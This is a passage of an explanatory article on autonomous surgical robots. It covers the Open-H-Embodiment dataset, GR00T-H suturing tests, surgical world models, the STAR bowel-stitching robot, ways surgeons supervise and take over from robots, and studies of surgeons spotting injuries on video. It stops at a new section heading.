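The largest open collection of medical robot recordings appeared in April 2026. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, describe 780 hours of video and kinematics from 20 robot platforms and more than 50 institutions. The largest earlier public set from a single surgical robot had about 20 hours. The new collection combines 119 datasets and also includes robotic ultrasound and flexible endoscopy:

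| Setting | Hours | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical procedures on people | 499 | 11 |
| Practice models and bench tasks | 119 | 57 |
| Simulation | 84 | 18 |
| Tissue outside the body | 75 | 27 |
| Living tissue, outside clinical procedures | 3 | 6 |

CMR Surgical, which makes the Versius robot, contributed 489 of the 499 clinical hours, and these cover only four procedures: prostate removal (169 hours), hysterectomy (122), hernia repair (119) and gallbladder removal (79). The collection also has recordings from the da Vinci Si and Xi, the models that hospitals use, but its inventory lists all of them as lacking measured kinematics. The collection's only measured movements from the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, therefore come from its research version.

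Each dataset comes with a document describing how its contributors recorded the demonstrations. The document includes the operator's skill level, which can range from expert surgeon to machine-learning researcher.

### Labels for 205 hours, and the missing ones

A single image often doesn't show what a robot should do next in a real operation, because that depends on what the surgeon has already done, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. Nelson and colleagues therefore released initial procedural labels for about 205 hours of the Versius recordings.

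People labelled only about 25 of those hours. They marked phases in 500 minutes of gallbladder removal and 1,000 minutes of hysterectomy, and shorter actions, called gestures, in the gallbladder videos. They also outlined instruments and anatomy in 32 minutes of hernia repair. The team trained a model on the hand-made labels and used it to label the full gallbladder and hysterectomy sets. On test videos, its accuracy was about 65% for gallbladder phases, 56% for gallbladder gestures and 75% for hysterectomy phases. Roughly a third of the machine-made phase labels for gallbladder removal are therefore probably wrong.

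Nelson and colleagues name three kinds of label that are still missing:

- **Instrument state.** Such a label could record, for example, whether the jaws are holding the thread or have just let it slip.
- **Tissue contact.** Scissors that hover a millimetre above a thread can look much like scissors that touch it.
- **Failures.** Labels could mark when a grasp slips or tissue tears, and what went wrong.

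The collection also consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so new labels alone would add few examples of failure. Some contributors did record failures, including about ten minutes from a gallbladder simulator.

### GR00T-H and the practice pad

To test whether the collection helps a robot, the team trained GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model, which computes movements from camera images and a written instruction. They started with GR00T-N1.6, NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model, and trained it further on 601 hours of real surgical recordings from Open-H. They then gave it a last round of training, called fine-tuning, on the particular task.

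The main test used the SutureBot practice pad. GR00T-H faced three rivals: the unmodified GR00T-N1.6; ACT, a smaller policy built on action chunking; and LingBot-VA, which predicts both video and movements. All of them trained on the suturing task, and each made 20 attempts:

| Policy | Needle through the wound | Complete suture |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
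| ACT | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| LingBot-VA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A suture here counted as complete once the knot was tightened, even if the thread was not cut. GR00T-H made only 20 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. LingBot-VA was tested in a separate session and had only 50 hours of surgical training data, so its result is weak evidence about that type of model.

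ACT had done better in the original SutureBot tests, where it completed 3 of 10 sutures, about the same rate as GR00T-H's 5 of 20. Nelson and colleagues attribute ACT's later decline to worn instruments and replacement cameras with slightly different optics. If they are right, broad training made GR00T-H more tolerant of changes in equipment, which would be valuable in a hospital. But the result doesn't show that GR00T-H sutures better than ACT on the equipment ACT was trained on.

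GR00T-H also did better than the other models on an unfamiliar wound under different lighting. It averaged 54% across three tasks tested separately, compared with 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 5% for ACT.

Another experiment varied the amount of suturing data used for fine-tuning. The figures are again averages over three separately tested tasks:

| Policy | About 2 hours | About 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
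| GR00T-H | 47% | 73% |
| ACT | 47% | 50% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 20% | 37% |

Three times as much data barely helped ACT but improved both larger models. Nelson and colleagues conclude that broad surgical training reduces the need for local data. However, their list of GR00T-H's training data includes SutureBot itself, so GR00T-H had probably already been trained on many of the demonstrations withheld from the other models in the two-hour test.

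The experiments also don't show which part of the collection helped. Versius recordings make up about four-fifths of the 601 hours, but the team limited them to 20% of the training steps so that they would not dominate. The team did not train a version of GR00T-H without them, so the gains could have come largely from the laboratory recordings, which resemble the tests much more closely.

### Why 64% of steps is not 64% of sutures

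GR00T-H also sutured pork belly with the skin on. The researchers divided the work into 29 steps and tested each one separately ten times. The average success rate was 64%. The robot picked up the needle and completed the three knot-tying steps every time, but it opened the wound in only 4 of 10 attempts. The two thread-cutting steps succeeded in 2 and 3 of 10 attempts.

As with the 17 tasks in SRT-H's sequence, a whole suture requires every step to succeed. The two cuts alone would both succeed only about 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), assuming that they are independent. If all 29 steps had a success rate of 64% and the robot could not retry, the chance of a complete suture would be

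$$0.64^{29} \approx 0.0000024$$

or about 1 in 400,000. Uneven rates with the same average make the product even smaller, while retries would raise it. Nelson and colleagues did not report any complete sutures on pork, so the 64% is best read as a guide to which movements need work.

They suggest that cutting fails because it requires a quick, precise movement, and they propose collecting more data on the weakest steps. They also list dangers that this data alone would not remove. GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a moving patient, and nobody has tested it on living tissue.

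### Generating video from robot movements

The team used the same collection to build Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, a world model (a program that predicts how a scene will change). It starts with one camera frame and 12 robot movements, then generates the 12 frames that should follow. The last frame becomes the starting point for the next 12. One model covers nine robot platforms, and researchers can use it to test policies or produce more training video.

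The team replayed recorded movements, each for 72 frames (about seven seconds), and compared the generated frames with the real video. The two matched closely on practice models but less closely on tissue, where reflections, hidden instruments and soft anatomy make prediction harder.

The comparison measures differences between whole pictures. A misplaced scissor tip covers few pixels, so it may hardly affect the score even if it would mean cutting the wrong tube. The team tried measuring instrument positions instead, but that did not work reliably across all the robots. The training data also contains few failures, so the model may show a grasp succeeding when a real one would slip.

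A video generator can also produce realistic images while modelling surgery poorly. In *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025), experts assessed eight-second surgical videos that Veo-3, a general video generator, had produced from single frames. The videos looked convincing, but the model did poorly at inferring the purpose of the surgical actions. *SAW* (2026) adds guidance by training a generator on 12,044 clips labelled with the path of the instrument tip. The generated clips of rare actions helped software recognise those actions in real video, which is less demanding than controlling a robot.

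In *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, He, Guo and colleagues (2025) turned generated video into demonstrations. They trained a video generator on 2,447 clips with expert descriptions, and some of the clips came from surgical channels on YouTube. A second model then estimated the robot movements that would have produced each generated video. For a needle pickup on a rubber pad, adding this synthetic data to real demonstrations reduced the policy's error in predicting recorded movements. However, Nelson and colleagues warn that prediction error is a poor guide to success on a robot.

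### Learning from video without movement labels

A world-action model uses a single network to predict the next images and the robot's next movements. It can learn how scenes change from ordinary video, without estimates of the movements shown, and learn how to act from labelled demonstrations.

*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video helped when the labelled data stayed fixed. Both versions of the model trained on the same 10,000 simulated demonstrations, but one had first trained on surgical video. With the video, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 63.5% to 77.8%. The largest gain, from 42% to 64%, was on a task in which two arms passed an object between them.

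The size of the benefit depended on when training stopped. In a further test, Bao and colleagues measured success at four points:

| Training steps on labelled data | Without surgical video | With surgical video |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 41.5% | 52% |
| 80,000 | 65.5% | 86% |
| 120,000 | 71.5% | 34% |
| 160,000 | 79% | 56.5% |

The main comparison was made after 80,000 training steps, when the version pretrained on video was at its best and the other was still improving. Comparing each version at its best cuts the advantage from about 20 percentage points to 7. Bao and colleagues suspect that the version pretrained on video later fitted its demonstrations too closely and lost some of what it had learned from the video. They report a similar benefit on recordings from a real robot but give no figures. Video pretraining therefore looks like a promising way to save training time, but the evidence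 that it produces a better robot is weak.

### When a small dataset is enough

More surgical data can also fail to help when it comes from a different task. SutureBot reports on a general robot model that received extra training on 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder surgery, before it was trained to suture. The model completed 13 of 40 suturing tasks, compared with 21 of 40 for the version without the extra training. The test was too small to show that the extra data did harm, but it showed no benefit. ACT, which had no general robot training, completed 30 of 40.

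A policy can also learn more from a few demonstrations if it has better depth information. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* used only 180 to 200 demonstrations per task. It first trained part of the system to judge distances, using 30,000 pairs of computer-generated images and some real surgical images. The robot then tied 7 of 10 knots in a model abdomen, whereas ACT tied none with the same demonstrations. Without the training on surgical images, the new system also tied none.

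The system grasped ex vivo gallbladders and made the dissection movement correctly in 6 of 10 attempts, but it did not cut any tissue. Computer-generated images cost much less than demonstrations, so for tasks like these, a team short of data might do better to improve the robot's depth perception than to record thousands more demonstrations.

### Who controls recordings from the operating room?

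Several parties have a claim on a recording of robotic surgery, and the rules differ between countries. The hospital usually stores the video and decides who may see it. The patient often has legal rights over it as health information, even without owning the file. The robot's maker may control the kinematic data (the recorded movements), because it comes from the maker's software. A hospital willing to share its videos may therefore be unable to provide the movement data.

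Agreeing to an operation is different from agreeing to let a company train a robot on a recording of it. Researchers may ask patients for specific consent, or an ethics board may allow them to use existing recordings without it. In the United States, research on properly de-identified records often needs no new consent. European law treats health data as especially sensitive and requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use it.

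A useful consent form would state whether companies may use the recording, whether it will become public and whether patients can withdraw it later. Withdrawal is hard to honour after publication. For example, the Open-H collection has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the data, including for commercial products, as long as they give credit. Its publishers could remove a recording from their own site, but not from other people's computers or from models already trained on it.

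Surgeons and other staff also have interests in how recordings are used, because a video may include their voices or faces, and kinematic data can reveal how well someone operates. JIGSAWS, for years the standard dataset of surgical robot movements, was partly a tool for assessing skill. Surgeons may reasonably want to know whether a recording they made to train a robot could also be used by an employer, insurer or court.

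To de-identify a recording, a hospital has to remove names and dates from the picture and the file, delete or alter the sound, and cut or blur any frames filmed outside the body, since the camera may film people in the room when someone takes it out to clean the lens. American privacy rules let the hospital either remove 18 listed types of identifier or have an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. If the hospital cuts frames from a robot recording, it must keep the remaining video aligned with the kinematics, or the policy will learn to match images with the wrong movements.

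A recording of the inside of an abdomen rarely identifies the patient by itself, but an unusual condition combined with a hospital and a date might. Nelson and colleagues mention ethics boards and privacy rules as obstacles to collecting such data. They do not explain how the patients in their 499 hours of clinical recordings consented, or how the contributors removed identifying details.

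## What does a surgeon do while the robot works?

Developers of autonomous surgical robots often promise to keep a "surgeon in the loop", a phrase that covers several different jobs. A surgeon who confirms every stitch has much more to do than one who approves a treatment map and then watches the robot follow it. The jobs also differ in what the surgeon can see and how much damage the surgeon can still prevent.

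### Six ways to supervise

In the oldest arrangement, the surgeon approves a plan before the robot starts, as with AquaBeam. A surgeon can also approve each action, in which case the robot positions its instrument and waits for permission before, for example, pushing a needle through tissue.

A surgeon who chooses the next task decides what the robot should achieve and leaves the movements to software. *MEDiC* (2024) describes a robot that pulls on tissue to expose the place where a surgeon wants to dissect. The software first builds a three-dimensional model of the tissue and sets up a simulation of how the tissue deforms. After the surgeon indicates the place, the software picks a point to pull from. As the robot pulls, the software compares the current exposure with the target and keeps adjusting to reduce the difference.

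Surgeons can also correct a movement already under way, by voice (as with SRT-H) or by entering a new position on a screen.

In shared control, the surgeon and the software influence the same instrument at the same time. A common form is the virtual fixture, a boundary or track that exists only in software. The surgeon moves the handles, and the robot resists or blocks any movement outside the permitted region. Marinho and colleagues, whose robot has sutured inside a model of a newborn's chest, used such limits to guide surgeons as they looped the thread. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* reports that the surgeons finished sooner with the guidance and found the task less physically demanding.

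Lastly, the surgeon may just watch the robot, with the power to stop it. One person can fill several of these roles in a single operation, as the operators of STAR, a bowel-stitching robot, have done.

| Role | What the surgeon sees | What the surgeon decides | What the surgeon can still reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A plan drawn on a scan or a three-dimensional image | Where the robot will cut or stitch | Everything until the robot starts, then only the part it has not yet done | AquaBeam, in patients; STAR, on artificial bowel and in live pigs |
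| Approving each action | The instrument in position, just before it acts | Whether to go ahead or reposition it | The position; a misplaced needle can come out but leaves a hole | STAR, in live pigs |
| Choosing the next task | The live picture | What the robot should do next, and where | The choice, until the robot completes a clip or cut | MEDiC, for exposing tissue |
| Correcting by voice or hand | The movement under way, or a stitch that missed | How to change the movement or position | A poor approach, but not a finished cut | SRT-H, on pig gallbladders ex vivo; STAR |
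| Sharing control | The live picture, sometimes with resistance in the handles | Every movement within the software's limits | Any movement, by stopping or moving back before it does damage | Marinho and colleagues' suturing aid |
| Watching, with power to stop | The robot's movements, often without its reasons | Whether to stop it | Only what the robot has not yet done when it stops | SRT-H's test on eight gallbladders ex vivo |

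The more a surgeon relies on stopping the robot, the more important it is to notice mistakes early. Approving each action makes this somewhat less urgent because the robot waits for approval, but it takes up much of the surgeon's time.

### STAR in open surgery

After removing a diseased piece of bowel, a surgeon has to join the two open ends. The stitches must be close and even, since the contents of the bowel can leak through a gap. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016), complications such as leaks occur in nearly 20% of colorectal surgeries.

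Engineers and surgeons at Children's National hospital in Washington and Johns Hopkins built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, to make this join. In the first version, published in 2016, the bowel lay outside the abdomen, where fixtures kept it fairly still. The team put fluorescent markers on the tissue. An infrared camera tracked them, a second camera measured the shape of the surface, and software calculated a row of stitches. The robot then placed the stitches while a person monitored each part of the process.

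Children's National's *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible* reports that the robot joined the bowel in four live pigs, all of which survived without complications. The fastest operation took 35 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for a surgeon working by hand. The team also compared the robot with experienced surgeons on pig bowel outside the body. The robot spaced its stitches more evenly, and its joins withstood higher pressure before leaking. It made about as many needle-placement errors as the surgeons.

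Peter Kim, one of the developers, said at the time that some or all of the technology could be in clinical use within two years, given the right partner. The next major version appeared six years later, and the team tested it on artificial bowel and pigs.

### STAR inside the abdomen

Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe a keyhole version with two robot arms, one for the stitching tool and one for the cameras. The bowel now moved with the animal's breathing, so the robot needed a more elaborate routine:

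1. A surgeon cut through the small bowel, hung its two open ends from the abdominal wall with threads and placed fluorescent markers at the corners.
2. The operator, who supervised the robot from a screen, requested a plan. A neural network followed the markers to detect the pause in each breath, and the cameras measured the bowel's surface during that pause.
3. The software proposed two plans with stitches 3 mm apart, one of which added extra stitches at the corners. It filtered out noise and checked whether the tool was likely to collide with tissue.
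4. The operator chose and approved a plan.
5. The robot moved to the first stitch, timing its arrival to the pause between breaths. The bowel stayed still for about 1.1 seconds, and the needle needed half a second to pass through it. An assistant cleared the loose thread, and the robot pulled the stitch tight.
6. The cameras measured the bowel again. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, the software recommended a new plan. Otherwise the operator could keep the old one.

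If a stitch missed one of the two layers, the operator shifted the target slightly and had the robot try again. The operator could also replace STAR's plan when the tissue moved, so heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* goes too far in describing the plan as fixed, with no possibility of deviation. But the robot depended on the markers and on people hanging the bowel within its reach.

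STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel that moved as if a patient were breathing. It needed 0.17 extra attempts per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using hand-held keyhole instruments. These counts are not quite equivalent, because an extra attempt meant a correction by the operator for the robot, but putting the needle in and immediately pulling it out for surgeons. The robot also spaced its stitches more evenly than either group of surgeons, but it took 55 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for surgeons using the da Vinci. Replanning and supervision added almost 20 minutes.

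### How much help STAR needed in live pigs

The team supervised the robot more closely during the operations on live pigs. The operator adjusted its position before the first stitch and approved every firing of the needle. The team also reduced the choice of plans and lowered the robot's speed. The pigs lived for a week, and the team then removed the joined bowel and raised the pressure inside it to a maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch.

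| Operation | Stitches | Corrections | Minutes | Result of pressure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 60 | Leaked at 0.23 psi |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 56 | Leaked at 0.12 psi |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | 66 | Reached the 1.2 psi limit |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | 67 | Reached the 1.2 psi limit |
| Surgeon with hand-held keyhole instruments, pig 5 | 21 | 9 | 26 | Reached the 1.2 psi limit |

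In live pigs, the robot placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, compared with 83% on artificial bowel. Saeidi and colleagues give 57.8% for the 2016 version, so the improvement was much smaller than it would appear from the 83%, though the newer robot also had the harder job of working inside the abdomen. The average correction was 3.9 mm, more than the planned distance between stitches. Swollen tissue, leaking gas, bending of the tool and differences in the animals' size all contributed to the errors.

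Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on several measures, including leaks. The pressure tests only weakly support that conclusion, because two of the four robotic joins leaked at less than a fifth of the limit, while the surgeon's join did not leak. All the pigs survived the week, and the robotic joins healed much like the surgeon's under the microscope. But the comparison group had only one pig, so the experiment can't show whether the robot's joins were better or worse.

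The surgeon also had to reposition the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, so the robot's need for correction was not unusual. But the surgeon noticed and fixed each problem as part of the same hand movement, whereas with STAR a person had to recognise the problem on a screen, work out an offset and restart the robot.

The operator worked from a flat picture, although the robot used three-dimensional measurements. The tool had no sensor to confirm that both layers of bowel were between its jaws, so a person had to check before the needle fired. The system also could not measure how hard the tip was pressing on tissue. Its sensor sat outside the body and gave six readings, too few to solve for the seven or more unknowns in the forces at the port and the tip. Saeidi and colleagues propose sensors near the tip for both problems.

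By their account, STAR is at level 3 because it generates plans and a person chooses among them. But in the pig surgeries, a person also approved every needle placement. The level describes who made the plan but gives little indication of how often the robot had to wait for a person.

### Assistive tasks, eye injections and a whole gallbladder

Researchers have since tried to remove some of STAR's constraints in experiments on live animals. Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong used no markers. Their software estimated depth from the camera images and learned to move by reinforcement learning, practising in a simulator and receiving a numerical reward for success. CUHK (2025) reports that a robot running this software pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal.

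MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* reports that the robot worked on a single pig of about 30 kg in a "supervised autonomy safety mode". No patient took part, despite the words "clinical validation" in the headline. Neither account gives a success rate. The three tasks carry very different risks, since a surgeon can easily let go of tissue or drop gauze, but a clip on the wrong vessel cuts off its blood supply. CUHK describes the robot as a possible "third hand", so the surgeon would keep operating while it helped.

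In January 2026, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published tests in which a robot called ARISE gave injections beneath the retina and into the tiny veins that drain it. Surgeons have trouble judging depth there through a microscope, so the robot's software combines several views and sensors to locate the needle. According to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*, an article from a patent law firm, every injection succeeded, both in pig eyes outside the body and in live animals. ARISE also reduced positioning errors by about 80% compared with injections by hand and by 55% compared with teleoperation.

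Quast doesn't give the number of injections, so it's hard to judge how reliable the perfect score is. After 20 successes in a row, for example, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The eye still seems a promising place for autonomy, because the task is short, the target is small and human hands shake. The surgeon could choose the target and let the robot hold the needle on it.

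In December 2025, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot's Toumai robot reportedly removed the gallbladder of a live pig, using an AI model trained on 23,000 recorded operations. Quast reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and adjusted itself to finish the others "with minimal correction". This would go well beyond SRT-H, which worked on dissected organs from dead animals.

But the evidence is much thinner. Quast notes that no peer-reviewed paper had appeared and that the claim concerns one pig. Readers also can't tell from the 88% figure which steps failed. Retrying a grasp of the gallbladder is routine, but having to cut the duct again could mean the first cut was in the wrong place. To judge the surgeon's role, readers would need a record of every correction, including who made it and what would have happened without it.

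### A robot that follows the surgeon's thread

The surgeon can sometimes keep operating while the robot works. In open surgery, a surgeon sewing a long wound has a needle holder in one hand and forceps in the other, so an assistant keeps the trailing thread taut and out of the way, letting go and taking hold again at each stitch. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a cheap robot arm with two webcams.

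The researchers recorded 160 demonstrations, less than an hour in total, in which one person teleoperated the arm while another handled the needle and thread. They then trained four policies. In a controlled test, the robot had to find and grasp a thread that a person held still. The best policy, a general-purpose robot model called π0, succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. Most failures came from misjudging depth. When they removed the blue surgical drape and exposed the clutter around the practice wound, π0's success rate fell from 75% to 50%. Two smaller policies that had learned only from the 160 demonstrations fell to 10%.

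A surgeon sewed a silicone pad with the robot's help in what Wang and colleagues call a live trial, meaning that the surgeon and robot worked together in real time. The trial involved no animal or patient. Over five rounds of five stitches each, the robot followed the thread correctly for 23 of the 25 stitches. In two rounds it missed the last stitch so badly that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct it.

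The robot did better here than in the controlled test partly because surgeons could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as they might for a human assistant. But a success rate of 92% per stitch would still cause frequent interruptions in a long closure. If the stitches were independent, the robot would succeed on 20 in a row only about 19% of the time (0.92²⁰).

The surgeon in this trial kept the riskiest work, driving the needle, and could tell at once when the robot had failed because the thread went slack or got in the way. When the robot misses the thread, the only result is usually a delay. But on living tissue, pulling too hard could tear a stitch out, and Wang and colleagues note that tests on silicone can't establish whether the robot pulls gently enough.

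### Augmented dexterity or whole procedures?

Researchers disagree about how much of an operation a robot should eventually do. In October 2024, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, and Gary Guthart, then chief executive of Intuitive, proposed "augmented dexterity". The robot would carry out subtasks such as suturing or removing damaged tissue, while the surgeon supervised closely and made the critical decisions (Buntz, 2024, *Beyond manual control*). Software could overlay the robot's plan on the live video so the surgeon could adjust the plan.

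*STITCH* (2024) applies this approach to suturing. The software estimates the needle's position from images and what engineers know about its shape and motion, then uses explicit equations to insert the needle, pull it out and pass it between grippers. An engineer can therefore check the estimated position against the real needle.

The best case for augmented dexterity is that surgeons keep the decisions that are hardest to automate. A short, well-defined task has a clear end, so developers can test it thoroughly and the surgeon can check the result before continuing. The surgeon also performs the steps before and after, and so stays familiar with the patient's anatomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* similarly argues for starting with camera work and exposure, which are routine burdens that need little surgical judgement. Some specialists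 cited in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* argue that replacing the surgeon is the wrong goal.

(Augmented dexterity also suits Intuitive's business, since the company sells robots that need a surgeon at the console. That is a reason to look closely at the argument, but doesn't make it wrong.)

Axel Krieger, who helped build STAR and now leads the SRT-H project at Johns Hopkins, eventually aims for full autonomy. In Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, he describes a move from robots that carry out specific tasks to ones that "truly understand surgical procedures". SRT-H's "step-level autonomy" is an intermediate stage, and his group plans to extend it to other operations.

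The best arguments for this aim concern access and error recovery. Saeidi and colleagues argue that autonomous robots could offer patients a standard technique that doesn't depend on their surgeon's experience or performance that day. If surgeons are scarce, a robot that takes over a whole step could free more of their time than one that returns control every minute. A robot that handles only isolated subtasks can't easily recover from a problem that began in an earlier one. SRT-H, by contrast, can retry a missed grasp before it moves on to the clip.

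STAR's results show why longer stretches of autonomy might matter. Its operations on live pigs averaged 62 minutes, compared with 26 for the surgeon, and a person had to supervise throughout. A robot like that makes a shortage of surgeons worse unless the supervisor needs less training than a surgeon or can do something else at the same time. Wang and colleagues also use the shortage to justify a more modest machine, their thread-following robot, since many hospitals lack trained assistants as well as surgeons.

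To decide between the two positions, researchers could compare three versions of the same operation in live animals: one teleoperated, one in which the robot does selected subtasks, and one in which it does a whole step. They would need to measure injuries as well as speed, and count all the surgeon's time, including setup, watching and corrections. The test should include difficult anatomy and bleeding. If the whole-step robot caused no more harm and substantially reduced the surgeon's time, Krieger's approach would look stronger. If surgeons had to watch it constantly or often took over too late, the extra autonomy would bring little benefit.

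No published experiment comes close to making this comparison. SRT-H completed a sequence of tasks, but on tissue that didn't bleed or move with breathing. STAR worked in live animals, but needed frequent help with a single type of task. For now, the evidence better supports augmented dexterity as a way to introduce autonomy into hospitals, but it doesn't settle how far autonomy should go later.

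### What a handover plan should specify

Whichever aim developers choose, control will sometimes have to pass between the robot and the surgeon. The team should agree beforehand on how this will happen. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, list the powers that such an agreement should assign: permission, initiation, veto, handover, rescue and accountability. The list comes from a framework that nobody has yet tested in practice, but it is a useful way to find gaps. For a robot that clips the cystic duct, the rules might look like this:

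| Item | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Permission | The robot may place a clip only after the surgeon confirms the critical view of safety |
| Initiation | The surgeon starts each clip, and the robot never goes on to cut by itself |
| Veto | The surgeon and the assistant beside the patient can each stop the robot |
| Handover | The screen shows who has control and whether the jaws are open, and the arm stays still until the surgeon has the handles |
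| Rescue | Someone at the table is ready to control bleeding or begin open surgery |
| Accountability | A named surgeon is in charge, and the system records every change of control |

The plan should also set a maximum time for a takeover, from the first warning to the surgeon's first controlled movement. Teams could measure takeover times in rehearsals. A few seconds may be acceptable while the robot is holding a camera, but far too long if scissors are closing on the wrong tube.

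"Stop" needs a precise definition. If the robot freezes while gripping tissue, the patient's next breath may pull the tissue against the grip. If it opens its jaws instead, it may release a vessel it was holding shut. The safest response depends on what the instrument is doing, so a single rule for every emergency could cause harm.

Marano and colleagues recommend judging control arrangements separately for each phase of an operation, because an arrangement that works in calm dissection may fail during heavy bleeding. The whole team also needs to know the plan, because a surgeon focused on the console image may miss what is happening in the room. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* adds that surgeons need training in when to rely on automation and how to resume direct control, since automation replaces some of their manual work with monitoring.

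### Supervising several robots, or one from far away

A surgeon could supervise several robots only if each needed attention for a small part of the time. In the live pigs, planning and supervision took about 19 of STAR's 62 minutes, or 30%. If two such robots each needed their supervisor 30% of the time, at unrelated moments, both would need help at once 9% of the time. With three robots, at least two would need help at once 22% of the time.

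Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out time spent just watching. STAR could safely wait before placing a stitch, so a queue would mainly have caused delays, but a bleeding patient needs immediate attention. A surgeon who turns from one patient to another also has to work out what the robot has done in the meantime. Supervising several robots therefore looks more realistic for machines that pause by themselves at safe points, with another surgeon available for emergencies. None of the trials described here tested one person supervising several robots.

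Operating from a distance adds delay. New Kerala's *Chinese Robot Performs Eye Surgery with 100% Success in Animal Tests* (2026) reports that Chinese surgeons have performed a retinal injection through a robot more than 4,000 km away. Light in an optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to cover that distance and return, and video processing and network equipment add more. In teleoperation, this delay affects every movement. An autonomous robot could make fine adjustments locally, so the distant surgeon would mostly send approvals and corrections.

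But a command to stop would still arrive late, or not at all if the connection failed. The robot would need to detect a lost connection and respond safely. A distant surgeon also can't press on a bleeding vessel or open the abdomen. New Kerala suggests that autonomous eye surgery could serve remote areas without specialists, but patients there would have the fewest alternatives if the robot failed. Without a specialist at the controls, a hospital there would still need someone beside the patient who could deal with the robot's failures.

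## Can a surgeon catch the robot's mistakes and take over?

When a robot makes a mistake, the supervising surgeon has to notice that something looks wrong, decide that the robot is at fault, and act before the mistake does harm. If a surgeon succeeded at each step nine times out of ten, and the steps were independent, they would prevent harm from only about 73% of mistakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Researchers have mostly studied catching mistakes and taking over separately, and rarely with an autonomous robot. The best evidence comes from studies of surgeons watching recorded operations, doctors judging advice from AI, and drivers taking over simulated cars.

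### Noticing an injury on the screen

Like a supervisor of a surgical robot, the 150 surgeons in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026) watched surgery they were not performing. Each watched five silent clips of keyhole bowel surgery, two to three minutes long, and in three of them the operating surgeon injured an organ. The viewers could not rewind. They had to click when they judged that an injury had occurred, then name the organ.

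Half the surgeons watched plain video, and the other half watched the same clips with an overlay from EUREKA, a commercial program that colours the ureter or the pancreas. Three senior surgeons had agreed on the "injury window" in each clip, the 10 to 18 seconds in which the harmful movements took place.

| Injury | Named the organ, plain video | Named the organ, with overlay | Did so within the window, plain video | Did so within the window, with overlay |
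|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 77.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

Only 4 of the 75 surgeons who watched plain video caught the first ureter injury as it happened, and 3 of 75 caught the second. The surgeon who performed the first operation also missed the injury, which doctors found two days later. Some of the clearest signs, such as urine leaking from the burned ureter, appeared only after the damage.

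Part of the delay came from the instructions, which required viewers to wait until they thought an injury had occurred. A robot's supervisor would try to step in sooner, and would also know what had happened earlier in the operation. But the viewers knew they were looking for injuries, which probably made them more alert than someone an hour into an uneventful operation. The percentages are based on only three injuries, so they are weak evidence about surgery in general.

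The overlay helped surgeons spot ureter injuries, though about four in five still missed each one while it was happening. It did not noticeably increase false alarms. In the two clips without an injury, 9% and 20% of surgeons with plain video reported one, compared with 12% for both clips with the overlay. Surgeons with a Japanese certificate in advanced keyhole surgery did better than other surgeons on two of the injuries when they had no overlay, but worse on the routine ureter case.

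Software can also make people look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the typical radiologist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and the radiologists looked at the images less often and for less time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set contained 14 such cases, so the typical radiologist went from finding about ten of these cancers to five or six. A surgeon might likewise watch less carefully while a robot raises no alarm.

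Some problems never appear in the camera image. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that surgeons at a console cannot clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or the team, and that the arms often collide with each other or with the assistant. But a supervisor who looks up to check for these problems can miss one inside the patient.

### Judging a wrong suggestion

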